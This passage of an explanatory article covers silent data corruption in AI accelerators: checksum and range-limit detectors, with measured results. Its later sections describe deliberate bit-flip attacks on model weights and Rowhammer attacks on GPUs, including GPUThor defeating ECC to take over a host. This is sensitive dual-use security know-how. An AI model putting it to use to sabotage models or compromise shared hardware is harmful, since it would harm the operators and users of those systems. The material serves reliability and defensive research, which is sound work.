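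The true false-alarm rate may be higher than the target of one per million products. In an earlier batch of 2,000 healthy products, the largest residual was 3.25 × 10^−6, which is above the threshold. At the target rate, only about one in 500 batches of that size would contain a false alarm.

Khosla then flipped bits in finished products and counted how often the check noticed. The table shows the number of detections in 200 trials.

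| Bits flipped | One flip | Two flips | Four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four high exponent bits | 166 | 193 | 200 |
| Four low exponent bits | 138 | 179 | 196 |
| Sign bit | 156 | 189 | 200 |
| Four high fraction bits | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| Three low fraction bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check caught 304 of the 400 errors caused by a single exponent-bit flip, or 76%. This was below the 90% pass mark that Khosla had set before collecting any data. The check also caught none of the 600 low-fraction errors.

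The size of the numbers explains much of this pattern. The matrices contained random values between −1 and 1, so a typical output was about 21, and the threshold corresponds to a change of about 13 in a row sum. Flipping a low fraction bit changes an output of 21 by at most 0.5. Flipping its sign changes it by 42, which the check can detect, but flipping the sign of an output of 5 changes it by only 10, which is below the threshold. Many of the missed exponent flips probably made a number smaller, since shrinking an output of 10 changes it by at most 10, which is also too little to detect.

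Li and colleagues found that bit flips that shrink a number change a network's answer less often than flips that enlarge it, and flips in the low bits of the fraction rarely matter. The checksum may therefore catch more than 76% of harmful errors, but Khosla didn't run a model to measure this. Even a harmless error, though, would have been useful evidence to an operator looking for a defective chip.

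Comparing one total per matrix instead of one per row makes the check much less sensitive. In an earlier version of the study, a single-total check like the global GPU check caught 179 of 400 single exponent flips and none of the 1,800 errors in sign or fraction bits. This type of check needs the least arithmetic, but it may be a poor choice at bfloat16, at least when it runs on stored outputs.

While auditing the results before publication, Khosla also found a programming mistake that other designers could easily repeat. Some exponent flips made the residual infinite or undefined, and the analysis program didn't count these as detections, which lowered the apparent detection rate by as much as 14 percentage points in some tests. In most programming languages, testing whether an undefined number is above a threshold returns "false", so a check has to explicitly treat such values as alarms.

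These results come from one GPU model and one kind of random matrix, and they cover only faults in finished outputs. Khosla warns against using the threshold on other hardware. Even the target rate of one false alarm per million products may be too high for some uses. A 32-layer language model with eight multiplications per layer performs 256 multiplications per token, so it would raise a false alarm about every 3,900 tokens, or about once every eight answers of 500 tokens. That is acceptable if the system only repeats one multiplication after each alarm, but not if each alarm takes a GPU out of service.

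### One check for the whole of attention

Attention is harder to check than an ordinary layer because it has a nonlinear step between two multiplications. The first multiplication scores how relevant the other tokens are to each token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the second multiplication uses these weights to average lists of numbers called value vectors. Ordinary checksums test the two multiplications separately and leave softmax unchecked.

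*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes a single check called Flash-ABFT. It adds the sum of each value vector's entries to that vector as an extra number, and the accelerator computes the weighted average of this number along with the rest. In the output, the extra number must equal the sum of the others. For example, the value vectors (5, 6) and (7, 8) have sums of 11 and 15. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the output is (6.5, 7.5), which adds up to 14, and the weighted average of 11 and 15 is also 14.

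In a simulated chip design, the check increased area by at most 5.3% and energy use by less than 1.9%. In tests with 10,000 single bit flips for each of four models, the check detected 96.9 to 98.9% of the flips. Another 0.6 to 2.7% were false alarms, in which the flip hit the checking circuit and the output was correct. The rest went undetected, some because they produced undefined numbers, a problem Khosla also encountered.

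The check seems to miss faults in the weights, because the extra number is calculated from the same weights as the output. Suppose a fault changes both weights in the example to 0.5. The output becomes (6, 7), which adds up to 13, and the average of 11 and 15 is also 13, so the check passes even though the output is wrong. The injected flips also hit the stored queries, from which the accelerator calculates the weights, so a detection rate near 98% is surprising. One possible explanation is that the test compared the checksum with the output of a fault-free run, which a chip in use wouldn't have. Titopoulos and colleagues also leave open how many of the detected errors would have changed a model's answer.

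### Checking less, or correcting less

Checking only the most fragile multiplications also saves work. Huang and colleagues protect the matrices whose output has no more values than their input, such as the one that reduces the number of values at the end of each transformer layer. These matrices account for 31 to 32% of the multiplication work in their three language models. Protecting them gave 80 to 90% coverage, depending on the model and task.

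Coverage here means the share of the accuracy loss that the protection avoids, not the share of errors it detects. The 31% saving is in the number of operations, not in measured delay. When a model generates one token at a time, the delay depends more on memory traffic, so the actual saving could be quite different.

In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that errors in two language models did the most damage in the last matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the feed-forward block. Both feed into normalisation, where one huge error distorts the scale and so changes every other value. Huang and colleagues proposed narrowing as the cause instead, but they identified much the same matrices, so a designer can choose which matrices to protect without knowing which explanation is right.

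ReaLM uses the checksums to decide which errors to leave uncorrected. It aims to save energy by running the chip at a lower voltage, which makes some circuits too slow and causes occasional errors. Recomputing after every error would use up much of the saving. The multiplications use 8-bit integers and add the results in 32-bit integers, so the checksums match exactly on healthy hardware and rounding causes no false alarms. The threshold for recomputing depends only on how much error the model can tolerate.

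Most matrices tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious damage. In the two fragile matrices, even a few large errors were harmful. ReaLM therefore ignores checksum differences below a certain size, counts the rest, and recomputes only if the count exceeds a limit. Xie and colleagues set the limits by injecting errors and accepting a 0.5-point loss of accuracy, or a rise of 0.3 in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

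The extra circuits take up 1.42% more area and use 1.79% more power. In one test, the team lowered the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 volts and injected the resulting errors into one resilient matrix of a small model. Perplexity rose by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM, which used 23% less energy than earlier methods. For the two fragile matrices, the energy saving was only about 2 to 3%.

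ReaLM covers only transient errors, on the assumption that permanent faults are fairly easy to detect, but the stress tests described earlier missed most of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. A chip that ignores small errors without recording them also discards early signs of a defect. ReaLM doesn't cover generating tokens for a single user either, because the accelerators it targets usually do that work in separate vector units.

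### A trial on faulty machines

The detection rates above all come from errors that researchers injected. Ma and colleagues tested a checksum on real faults, using the 15 faulty nodes from the training experiments described earlier. They added the check to every linear layer, in both the forward and backward passes, while training an eight-layer model. They used 32-bit floating point instead of the usual bfloat16 to satisfy the condition for the classical threshold.

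The check raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 nodes, node 14, and few or none on the others. Ma and colleagues conclude that checksums don't detect silent corruption reliably and that recomputing the results may be the best solution.

They offer three possible explanations. The errors may have been too few or too small to exceed the threshold. On node 10, about one attention output in 210 had been wrong, sometimes by a factor of more than 1,000. They estimate that this would change a row sum by a factor of about five, which they consider unlikely to trigger an alarm. The check may also have made the accelerators wait, and some of these defects appear less often when a chip is less busy. Finally, the errors may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications, which the check doesn't cover.

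The first explanation concerns the threshold as much as the checksums. According to Gao and colleagues, thresholds based on worst-case bounds are 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the actual rounding errors, so they miss most detectable faults. The trial used a threshold of this kind, and a tighter one might have caught more faults. The third explanation can't apply everywhere, since ByteDance traced some of its corruption to matrix multiplications, but it may be true of these nodes.

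The number format could also have mattered. Ma and colleagues had measured the nodes' errors in bfloat16, and some defective GPUs at ByteDance failed in one format but computed correctly in another. Node 14 had rarely produced wrong values when the team compared its results block by block in bfloat16, but it often set off the check in 32-bit arithmetic.

Some nodes may have produced no errors for the checksums to detect. In the same block-by-block comparison, three nodes produced no wrong values and three others produced them only in the backward pass. The checksum trial recorded alarms in a 32-bit run but did not count the wrong values in that run. A detection rate therefore cannot be calculated from the trial, and "one node in 15" is not one.

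In the injection studies, the researchers know exactly how many errors there were, but they put most of them where the check would look, often as a single large change in a finished matrix product. The high detection rates show that a checksum can catch such errors if its threshold suits the hardware and the data. They don't show what share of real defects produces errors of that kind. ByteDance's detector did find some real faults in production by combining checksums with recomputation.

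For now, an alarm from a well-calibrated checksum is a good reason to recompute the product, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence that a chip is healthy. A more informative trial would run a calibrated bfloat16 check on defective machines, preferably before the final rounding, and compare every matrix product with the same product computed on a healthy machine.

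## Limiting and spotting abnormal values inside the network

A range check compares every value with the range its layer normally produces. It is simpler than a checksum, which tests whether a multiplication is correct, because it tests only whether each value is plausible. It catches many harmful errors, since very large wrong values cause most of the harm. It can also catch errors that begin outside the matrix multiplications, as long as they make a value abnormally large.

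### Setting a range limit

Range limits are the lowest and highest values that a layer may pass on. To set them, engineers run the trained model on clean, representative inputs and record the smallest and largest activations in each layer. They usually add a margin because new inputs may produce activations slightly outside the recorded range. When the model is in use, the system compares each activation with the limits and flags or changes any that fall outside them.

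Each layer needs its own limits. When Li and colleagues measured AlexNet in 2017, normal values ran from −692 to 663 in the first layer and from −5.5 to 15.8 in the last. With their 10% margin, the last layer's limits would be about −6.1 and 17.4. A single set of limits for the whole network would have to be wide enough for the first layer, so it would let a value of 600 through in the last.

The 2017 design runs the check on the host, the ordinary processor that hands work to the accelerator. A layer's output stays in the accelerator's shared buffer while the next layer uses it, so the host can inspect it without stopping the computation. In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues add that hardware can merge the check with the activation function. For example, max(0, x), which turns negatives into zero, becomes min(max(0, x), L), where L is the upper limit. This takes one more comparison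 per value.

If values are checked only at the activation functions, a fault between them can spread before it is corrected. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, give an example with two activation functions, whose limits are 10 and 1,000. A fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026. The next layer spreads this value to all its outputs, and the second limit only reduces them to 1,000. Without a fault, pooling can't produce a number larger than its largest input, so the limit of 10 applies to its output too. Their tool, Ranger, therefore repeats each limit after pooling and similar steps, which here reduces the 1,026 to 10 before it spreads.

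### Rerunning or clipping

A system can respond to an abnormal value by discarding the answer and running the model again, which gives the right result if the fault was transient. It can instead clip the value, replacing it with the nearest limit, and continue. In the earlier example of the misread truck, a flipped bit turned 0.75 into 49,152. If the layer's upper limit were 20, clipping would reduce the error from about 49,151 to about 19, which the later layers would probably mask.

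Clipping suits systems with a deadline. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car must process each camera frame within 33 milliseconds. They also cite an object detector that needs 25.5 milliseconds per frame. Running it twice would take 51 milliseconds, while clipping adds very little time.

Clipping can also hide a defective chip by making its errors smaller. A system that clips values should therefore count how often it does so on each device. A device with a much higher count than the others would be worth testing.

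### Early results on image networks

Li and colleagues tested their detector with 180,000 single bit flips in three image classifiers. It caught 92.5% of the harmful flips, but it also raised false alarms for harmless ones, equal to about 10% of all flips injected. If 1% of flips were harmful, the detector would raise roughly ten false alarms for every harmful flip it caught. Chen and colleagues put the detector's false-positive rate at over 30%, and their own version of it increased computation by 74%.

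The 92.5% figure also comes from favourable cases. Li and colleagues left out a fourth classifier and two narrow number formats because errors in them rarely produced values far outside the normal range.

Ranger clips out-of-range values instead of raising an alarm. Chen and colleagues set its limits to the largest values recorded on a fifth of each network's training data, with no added margin. They injected single bit flips into six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. For the steering networks, the table shows the average result across four definitions of a harmful fault, ranging from a 15-degree error in the steering angle to a 120-degree error.

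| Network | Harmful faults without Ranger | With Ranger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers, average | 14.92% | 0.44% | 34-fold |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% | 50-fold |
| Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% | 3-fold |

In one test, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.6 to −46.5 degrees, and clipping brought it back to 156.9. Dave benefited less because its last step is an arctangent, which can turn a small remaining error into a large change of angle.

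Ranger increased the number of operations by 0.53% and the measured running time by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. None of the eight networks lost accuracy on clean inputs.

For these results, Chen and colleagues assumed error-correcting memory and no faults in the control circuits. They also left out the last layer, where limits didn't help because its values directly decide the answer. They suggest duplicating that layer, which holds only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16, the largest network they tested. Their main tests used a 32-bit fixed-point format. Ranger does better with a wide-range format, because a single bit flip can then produce the huge values that clipping handles best.

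Tighter limits catch more faults but distort more normal values. For a retrained version of Dave, Chen and colleagues set the limit at the 99.9th percentile of the recorded values instead of the maximum. This reduced the share of harmful faults from 22.5% without protection to 2.9%. The average steering error on clean inputs rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. But the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose by 41%, so the steering probably became much worse in a few frames. The car would make these mistakes on every drive, whereas particle strikes are rare.

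### Errors that stay within the limits

A range limit can't detect a wrong value that falls inside the normal range. In AlexNet's first layer, a fault could turn 5 into 600 without being detected. A limit misses nearly every value that a fault turns into zero, since zero is normal in most layers. In the simulated permanent GPU defects described earlier, 51% of the corrupted values had become zero. Range limits therefore work much better against single flips in a high exponent bit than against defects that set part of a matrix to zero.

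Dr. DNA, a method from Meta, looks at how activations are distributed as well as at their extremes. Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems*, describe how it works. Before deployment, the software picks random positions in each layer and builds a histogram of the values at each position on clean inputs. During inference, it combines three measures into one abnormality score:

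- how rare the current value is at that position
- how far the values across the whole layer have shifted from their usual distribution
- whether any value is outside the layer's range

If the score is far above the usual level, the system stops the inference early. It can also replace an abnormal value with one drawn at random from the histogram.

The first measure can detect a value that is normal for the layer but unusual for its position. The second can detect many small changes that together shift the distribution, such as a block of zeros. Jiao and colleagues tested ten image models with corrupted weights. Dr. DNA detected 95% of the corruptions on average, with a false-positive rate of 3%, while a simple minimum and maximum check detected 73%, with a false-positive rate of 7%. Correcting values with limits taken from the histograms added less than 3% to the running time, and drawing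 replacement values added up to 18%.

If the 3% applies to each clean answer, most alarms on healthy hardware would be false. For example, if a fault corrupts one answer in a million, Dr. DNA would raise about 30,000 false alarms per million answers and usually one true alarm. As with checksums, one alarm can justify a rerun but not taking a GPU out of service.

Small errors are also hard to detect in language models. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector for training that recomputes part of attention and adds a check called the Residual Gain Guard. In a small Llama model, it caught 43% of corruptions affecting ten values and 86% of those affecting 100,000. Across the two models tested, it missed 45 corruptions of the attention weights at each of three sizes, so larger corruptions there were no easier to detect. Attention weights always lie between 0 and 1, which limits what a check on magnitudes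 can detect. The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean training steps.

### Valid inputs that look like faults

An unusual input can push a healthy network's values outside their recorded range. VGG16 exceeded its limits on five of 50,000 clean test images, which is probably far more often than a healthy chip corrupts an answer. Each time this happens, a detector triggers one unnecessary rerun. If a second chip gives the same abnormal value, the input is the likely cause and the system can accept the answer.

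Clipping is riskier because it changes the result without a second run. Chen and colleagues found that clipping values to the limit did no measurable harm, but VGG16 gave wrong outputs for three of five inputs when they set out-of-range values to zero instead. Their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the tests give little evidence about how clipping affects unusual images, such as a truck lying on its side in snow. Such an image might produce abnormal activations, and clipping them could remove the only sign that the input is unfamiliar.

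Language models make this problem worse because some of their correct values are unusually large. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, plotted the values in three layers of Vicuna, a seven-billion-parameter model, during a fault-free run. Most were close to zero, but one layer also had a few very large ones. Suppose one of these is 3,000 and the limit is 2,500. Clipping it to the limit reduces it by a sixth, but setting it to zero removes it entirely and may cause the model to give a wrong answer. Raising the limit to 6,000 would preserve the outlier, but a fault could then turn an ordinary 0.5 in the same layer into 5,000 undetected.

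Limits also depend on the kind of text used to set them. Sun, Zhu and colleagues set limits for a question-answering task using other datasets, such as tweets and translations. With no faults injected, the model lost 1.09 to 1.81% of its correct answers. They compare this loss with unprotected models, in which 0.92 to 3.03% of single bit flips spoil an answer. But the loss from mismatched limits affects every user, while bit flips affect only the rare answers in which a fault occurs. Even if every answer contained a bit flip, limits this badly matched might do as much harm as good. The test used only 50 questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

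### Taking limits from the first token

FT2 avoids the mismatch by setting new limits for each request. While the model generates the first token, FT2 records the smallest and largest value in each protected layer. It doubles these values and uses them as limits for the rest of the answer, clipping any value outside them. FT2 needs no advance profiling, which would have taken up to 217.5 hours on one GPU for some of the tested models and tasks.

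The limits are doubled because limits taken directly from the first token can clip normal values. In one test on mathematics problems, this clipping made the model's answers worse than having no protection. Multiplying the limits by 1.25 was enough to fix this, and larger factors worked about equally well.

FT2 protects a linear layer (a matrix multiplication) only if no scaling step or activation function comes before the next linear layer. Such a step would shrink a huge value, so errors in the other layers are less dangerous. Under this rule, FT2 protects the last matrix in the attention block and the last in the feed-forward block, both of which had also proved fragile in the fault tests on ReaLM. It also protects the matrix that produces the value vectors and, in Llama-type models, one of the matrices that lengthen the list of values in the feed-forward block.

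The software also replaces undefined numbers (NaN) with zero. In float16, numbers from 1 up to but not including 2 have the exponent field 01111. Flipping its top bit gives 11111, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN. Replacing a NaN with zero usually does little harm, because each block of the model adds its output to its input, so the earlier information still reaches later blocks.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested FT2 on seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and their study ran over 11 million fault injections in total. They assumed error-correcting memory and one faulty computation per answer, with one or two flipped bits. FT2 reduced silent corruptions by 92.92% on average and increased running time by 3.42% on average and 8.91% at worst. With FT2, 0.25% of faults still corrupted an answer, compared with 2.83% with Ranger, which protects only activation functions. The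 rate was 0.20% when FT2 used limits profiled in advance.

The 0.25% includes any answers that clipping itself spoiled, so the doubled limits can't have done much harm on these questions. But the answers were only 60 or 180 tokens long. In an answer of several thousand tokens that moves from prose to code, the first token may be a poor guide to which values are normal later.

FT2 also sets no range limit while the model generates the first token. Sun, Zhu and colleagues consider this acceptable because that step took at most 8.33% of the running time in their examples, and because the first token is often an unimportant word such as "the". But Huang and colleagues found this step to be one of the more vulnerable, both in programming and in yes/no questions. Their method of generating the first token twice would protect the model during much of this step.

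On a defective GPU, the limits may be wrong. If an error produces 49,152 during the first token, doubling it to set the limit gives 98,304, which is more than float16 can represent, so that layer has no effective upper limit for the rest of the answer. Sun, Zhu and colleagues argue that a second fault in the same layer is very unlikely, which is true of particle strikes, but a defective multiplier can cause repeated errors in the same layer.

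### Deciding from the output whether to rerun

*RetryTrigger* (Jiao and Yu, 2026) checks the model's output rather than its internal values. It records statistics such as the probability of the most likely token, its lead over the alternatives, and how long the inference took. A small decision-tree model then uses them to predict whether rerunning the inference would be worthwhile. In tests on seven models, this reduced silent corruptions by 93% on average and by 95% at best, and added 4.1% to the computation on average. Rerunning an inference doubles its computation, so the system can have rerun only about 4% of inferences.

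RetryTrigger can respond to faults that never push a value outside its range, if they change the output statistics. It would miss a fault that makes the model give a wrong answer with normal confidence. An unusually hard question can also make the output probabilities look abnormal, and a rerun on fault-free hardware then gives the same uncertain answer. Several of the seven models are small, and two, RoBERTa and BioMedBERT, analyse text instead of generating it, so the averages may not apply to a large chatbot.

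### Designing a model to tolerate errors

The simplest way to make the model itself more tolerant of faults is to choose a number format with no more range than the network needs. In AlexNet, reducing the whole-number part of a 32-bit fixed-point format from 21 bits to five lowered the estimated failure rate of the arithmetic circuits from 0.42 to 0.002 FIT. In ConvNet, a smaller classifier, the rate fell only from 2.45 to 1.73 FIT.

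A narrow number format removes many of the errors that a range limit would have caught, so the benefits of combining the two don't multiply. Li and colleagues estimated that their detector would cut an accelerator's failure rate by 96% in 32-bit floating point, from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT, but by only 70% in float16, from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT. They note that the remaining errors are harder to detect because they lie within the normal range, so they rely on hardened latches to handle them.

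Training can also make a network more tolerant of faults. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* lists fault-aware training as a class of protection that uses the redundancy already in a network. In bit-error training, the software copies the weights before each training step and flips each bit of the copy with a small probability. It uses the damaged copy to compute the model's output and the weight updates, then applies the updates to the undamaged weights. Since different bits flip at each step, the network can't depend too heavily on any single weight. The randomness matters, as Deutsch and colleagues found when they trained an AlexNet model with one fixed fault. The model apparently adapted to that fault and did badly without it.

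Limiting the size of the weights during training also reduces the effect of bit flips. If int8 weights cover the range from −1 to 1, flipping the top bit changes a weight by 1. If training keeps all weights between −0.25 and 0.25, the same 256 levels cover a quarter of the range, and the flip changes a weight by only 0.25. The network's output must then also depend on more weights, so an error in one matters less.

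### Using the tolerance to save energy

Designers can use this tolerance to lower the supply voltage. The energy a circuit needs to switch is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.9 to 0.72 volts saves about 36% of that energy. The lower voltage also slows the arithmetic circuits and can make weak memory cells return wrong bits. The weak cells are in different places on each chip, so a model has to tolerate many error patterns.

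The ReaLM checksum design described earlier made this reduction for one resilient matrix and saved 23% of the energy, but it saved only 2 to 3% for the two most fragile matrices. Tolerating faults therefore saves energy mainly in the parts of a model that need little protection.

On the resilient matrix, the planned errors used up almost all the quality loss that ReaLM allowed, leaving little margin for unplanned faults. How much this matters depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a model has 10 million 8-bit weights and has been trained to tolerate random errors in one bit per 1,000. It can then tolerate 80,000 flipped bits, and one more from a particle strike would make almost no difference. But a model trained on scattered flips may not tolerate a defect that corrupts a whole row of a matrix, because the errors are concentrated in one place.

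Ageing is a particular concern at low voltage. Chip designers normally set the voltage higher than necessary, partly because circuits slow down with age, and running at low voltage uses up this margin. At ByteDance, 40% of the GPU corruption cases first appeared after about a year of use, at normal voltage. *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems* (Dave, Marchisio and colleagues, 2022) mentions razor flip-flops, storage circuits that detect late signals, as an optional component. A chip with these circuits could count its timing errors and raise the voltage when they exceed the rate the model was trained to tolerate.

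## Faults caused on purpose

A deliberate fault is one that somebody causes to change what a system does. The physical result can be the same as that of a particle strike, such as one flipped bit in a stored weight, but the attacker chooses which bit to flip.

Suppose a model takes up a billion bits, and flipping any one of 1,000 critical bits ruins its answers. A random flip has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a critical bit, and 100 random flips have about a 1 in 10,000 chance. An attacker who knows which bits are critical and can flip any of them needs only one flip. Expected accuracy after a fault, the measure that Tyagi and colleagues use, would hardly show this danger. If the model is 80% accurate and a critical flip reduces that to zero, its expected accuracy after one flip is still 79.9999% when all bits are equally likely to flip.

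In some models, a realistic estimate is that on the order of one weight bit in a million is critical, meaning that flipping it alone can make the model fail. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three per 10,000. Perplexity usually stayed close to normal, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of 500 trials and once reached 6,442. The affected layers have about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. If one critical bit caused each failure, about one bit in four million is critical, or around 180 in all. The paper also found single bits that could cause such a failure alone.

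### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random and chosen bit flips in the integer weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 labels. The chance that 13 random flips would hit exactly those bits is less than one in 10^93, although other sets of bits would also have worked.

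An attacker hardly needs to search for harmful bits in floating-point weights. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of a randomly picked weight was enough to break ResNet-18. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights and found that in most of them, 40 to 50% of the weights had a bit whose flip lowered accuracy by more than a tenth. If half the weights have one such bit among their 32, about one bit in 64 is harmful, so even an attacker who can't control where the flips land has a good chance of doing damage. Integer formats remove most of these bits, which protects well against accidental flips, but an attacker can still target the few that remain.

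Large language models have far more weights but are still vulnerable to a single chosen bit flip. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) reduced Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models to below random guessing on two standard tests by flipping one bit. This worked in both bfloat16 and int8. The damage isn't always obvious. *TFL* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SilentStriker, that makes a model's answers wrong while keeping the text fluent.

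Keeping a model private may not protect it much from these attacks, because many companies build their products on open models, whose weights anyone can study. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), researchers chose bits in open language models and flipped the same bits in models that add image input to them. The accuracy of the models with image input fell by at least half, without a new search for vulnerable bits. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) considers an attacker who doesn't know the weights.

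### How reading memory can change it

An attacker also needs a way to flip bits in someone else's memory. Main memory stores each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Each read activates a whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose enough charge to flip its bit. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer. The attacker reads only their own program's memory, so ordinary access permissions don't prevent the attack.

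Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory and ECC switched off. Only eight bits flipped in the four sections of memory they tested. Two of these bits could fall on the top exponent bit of a float16 weight. One such flip lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 80.26% to 0.02%, and the accuracy of the other four image classifiers they tested fell to about 0.1% or less. Two other flips fell on fraction bits and lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

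A real attacker has fewer bits to choose from than one who changes weights in a simulation, because only some memory cells are weak enough to flip. The accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts, with a different weight on the weak cell each time, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy 99% of a model's accuracy. None of the flips could change the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

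This limit has since become much weaker. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 on the A6000 in the 2025 study. Other researchers found most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs they tested vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

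The large GPUs in data centres mostly use HBM memory instead, and neither Toronto study produced flips on the HBM cards it tested. Cards with GDDR6X memory and newer GDDR6 cards also showed none. Lin and colleagues warned in 2025 that error-correcting codes inside newer memory chips can hide single flips, so a card without visible flips may still be vulnerable.

### Several flips at once against ECC

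ECC corrects any single flip, so it stopped the 2025 attack. That July, NVIDIA said in a notice that enabling ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). On the A6000, ECC uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%.

The error-correcting code (ECC) on these cards protects memory in 16-byte groups. It can't repair two flips in a group and may miscorrect three. Accidental flips rarely fall in the same group, but an attacker can keep disturbing the same rows until several flips fall in one group. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 groups with two flips and two with three across their four cards.

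They then repeated the attack on an A6000 with ECC on. Double bit flips crashed the GPU about once an hour. If each reset takes 18 minutes, a typical repair time in the cloud, the machine is unavailable 22.7% of the time. Within 18 hours, the GPU also ran out of spare rows in one section of memory and reported itself as faulty. An operator might well replace it without suspecting an attack.

One triple flip caused no crash, but the error-correcting code flipped a fourth bit instead of repairing the three, so the data stayed wrong. The researchers used this error to gain full control of the host computer. Some double flips also worked, because programs on the GPU could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after the hardware detected the error. The researchers didn't use these errors to damage a model, but someone who controls the host can replace the model and any software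 that checks it.

Researchers demonstrated the attack on a real card, so Kaspersky's *GPUThor* (2026) understates it by saying that it bypasses ECC "in theory". The attacker still has to run a program on the victim's GPU, and finding usable flips with ECC on took about four days. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* noted that nobody was exploiting the 2025 version. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers planned to release the code for the new version on 15 November 2026. The researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware.

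NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), written for sites that share computers for research, summarises it and adds that operators shouldn't treat ECC as a complete protection. NVIDIA recommends the following:

- keep ECC on
- use the host's IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach
- choose data-centre cards where security matters more
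- watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced memory rows
- review which users share a GPU

NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. Lin and colleagues agree about double flips, but report that the triple flip gave them control of the host even with the IOMMU on. Monitoring also has gaps, because the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and a triple flip doesn't trigger the replacement of a memory row. A sudden rise in corrected errors is still a useful warning, because an attacker looking for triple flips will usually cause many single flips first.

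Stronger codes could correct several bit flips in a group, but they would need more storage and memory bandwidth than the current code. Nobody has yet shown how small that overhead could be on a GPU.

### Checking that the weights haven't changed

Software can compute a short fingerprint of the weights when it loads the model and check later that the weights still match it. This catches a changed weight however many bits have flipped, even if the new value looks normal.

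The simplest fingerprint is a sum, which detects accidental faults but doesn't protect against an informed attacker. For example, flipping one bit in each of the weights 10 and 70 can turn them into 74 and 6, which leaves their sum at 80. Two random flips would hardly ever cancel, but an attacker can look for pairs that do. The checksum for matrix multiplication has the same weakness, even when the system saves the sums of the weights in advance, because two such changes in one row leave its sum unchanged. In floating-point formats, an attacker can also look for changes that stay below the threshold for rounding errors.

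A designer can fix the first problem by multiplying each weight by a secret random number before adding. With multipliers of 3 and 5, the sum in the example changes from 380 to 252. A cryptographic hash gives stronger protection because nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. Changing a weight alters about half the bits of a 256-bit fingerprint, so an attacker would have to flip about 128 particular bits to make the stored fingerprint match.

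Most of the time needed for a check goes to reading all the weights again. For a 14-gigabyte model on a GPU that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second, a check takes at least 14 milliseconds. Checking once a minute uses about 0.02% of the GPU's time, but a corrupted weight would stay in use for 30 seconds on average. Checking before every token would eliminate most of that delay, but for a single user it would at least double the time per token, much as a separate checksum program would.

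It takes less work to check only some parts of a network and make those parts attractive to the attacker. Lin and colleagues mention honeypot neurons, which are deliberately vulnerable. An attacker who searches for the most damaging bits is likely to pick a bit in one of these neurons and be detected. This works only as long as the attacker can't tell which neurons are honeypots.

### Range limits that the attacker knows

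Range limits make an attack harder, but they don't prevent it. Hong and colleagues replaced AlexNet's activation function with one that never outputs more than 6. The share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 3%, and most of the remaining flips reduced accuracy by less than a tenth. The smaller of their two AlexNets has 2.5 million weights, so 3% would be about 75,000, and an attacker needs to corrupt only one. Hong and colleagues concluded that such limits can't stop these attacks in general, and the change often requires retraining the model from scratch.

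Guo and colleagues designed their attack to keep the changed weight within the normal range for its layer, so a range check on the weights would not detect it. The activation limits described earlier might, because a bad weight could still push activations out of range. But an attacker who knows those limits could search only for flips that keep the activations within them too. This would leave fewer bits to choose from, and nobody knows how many language models would still have a critical bit.

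### Separating users and counting accesses

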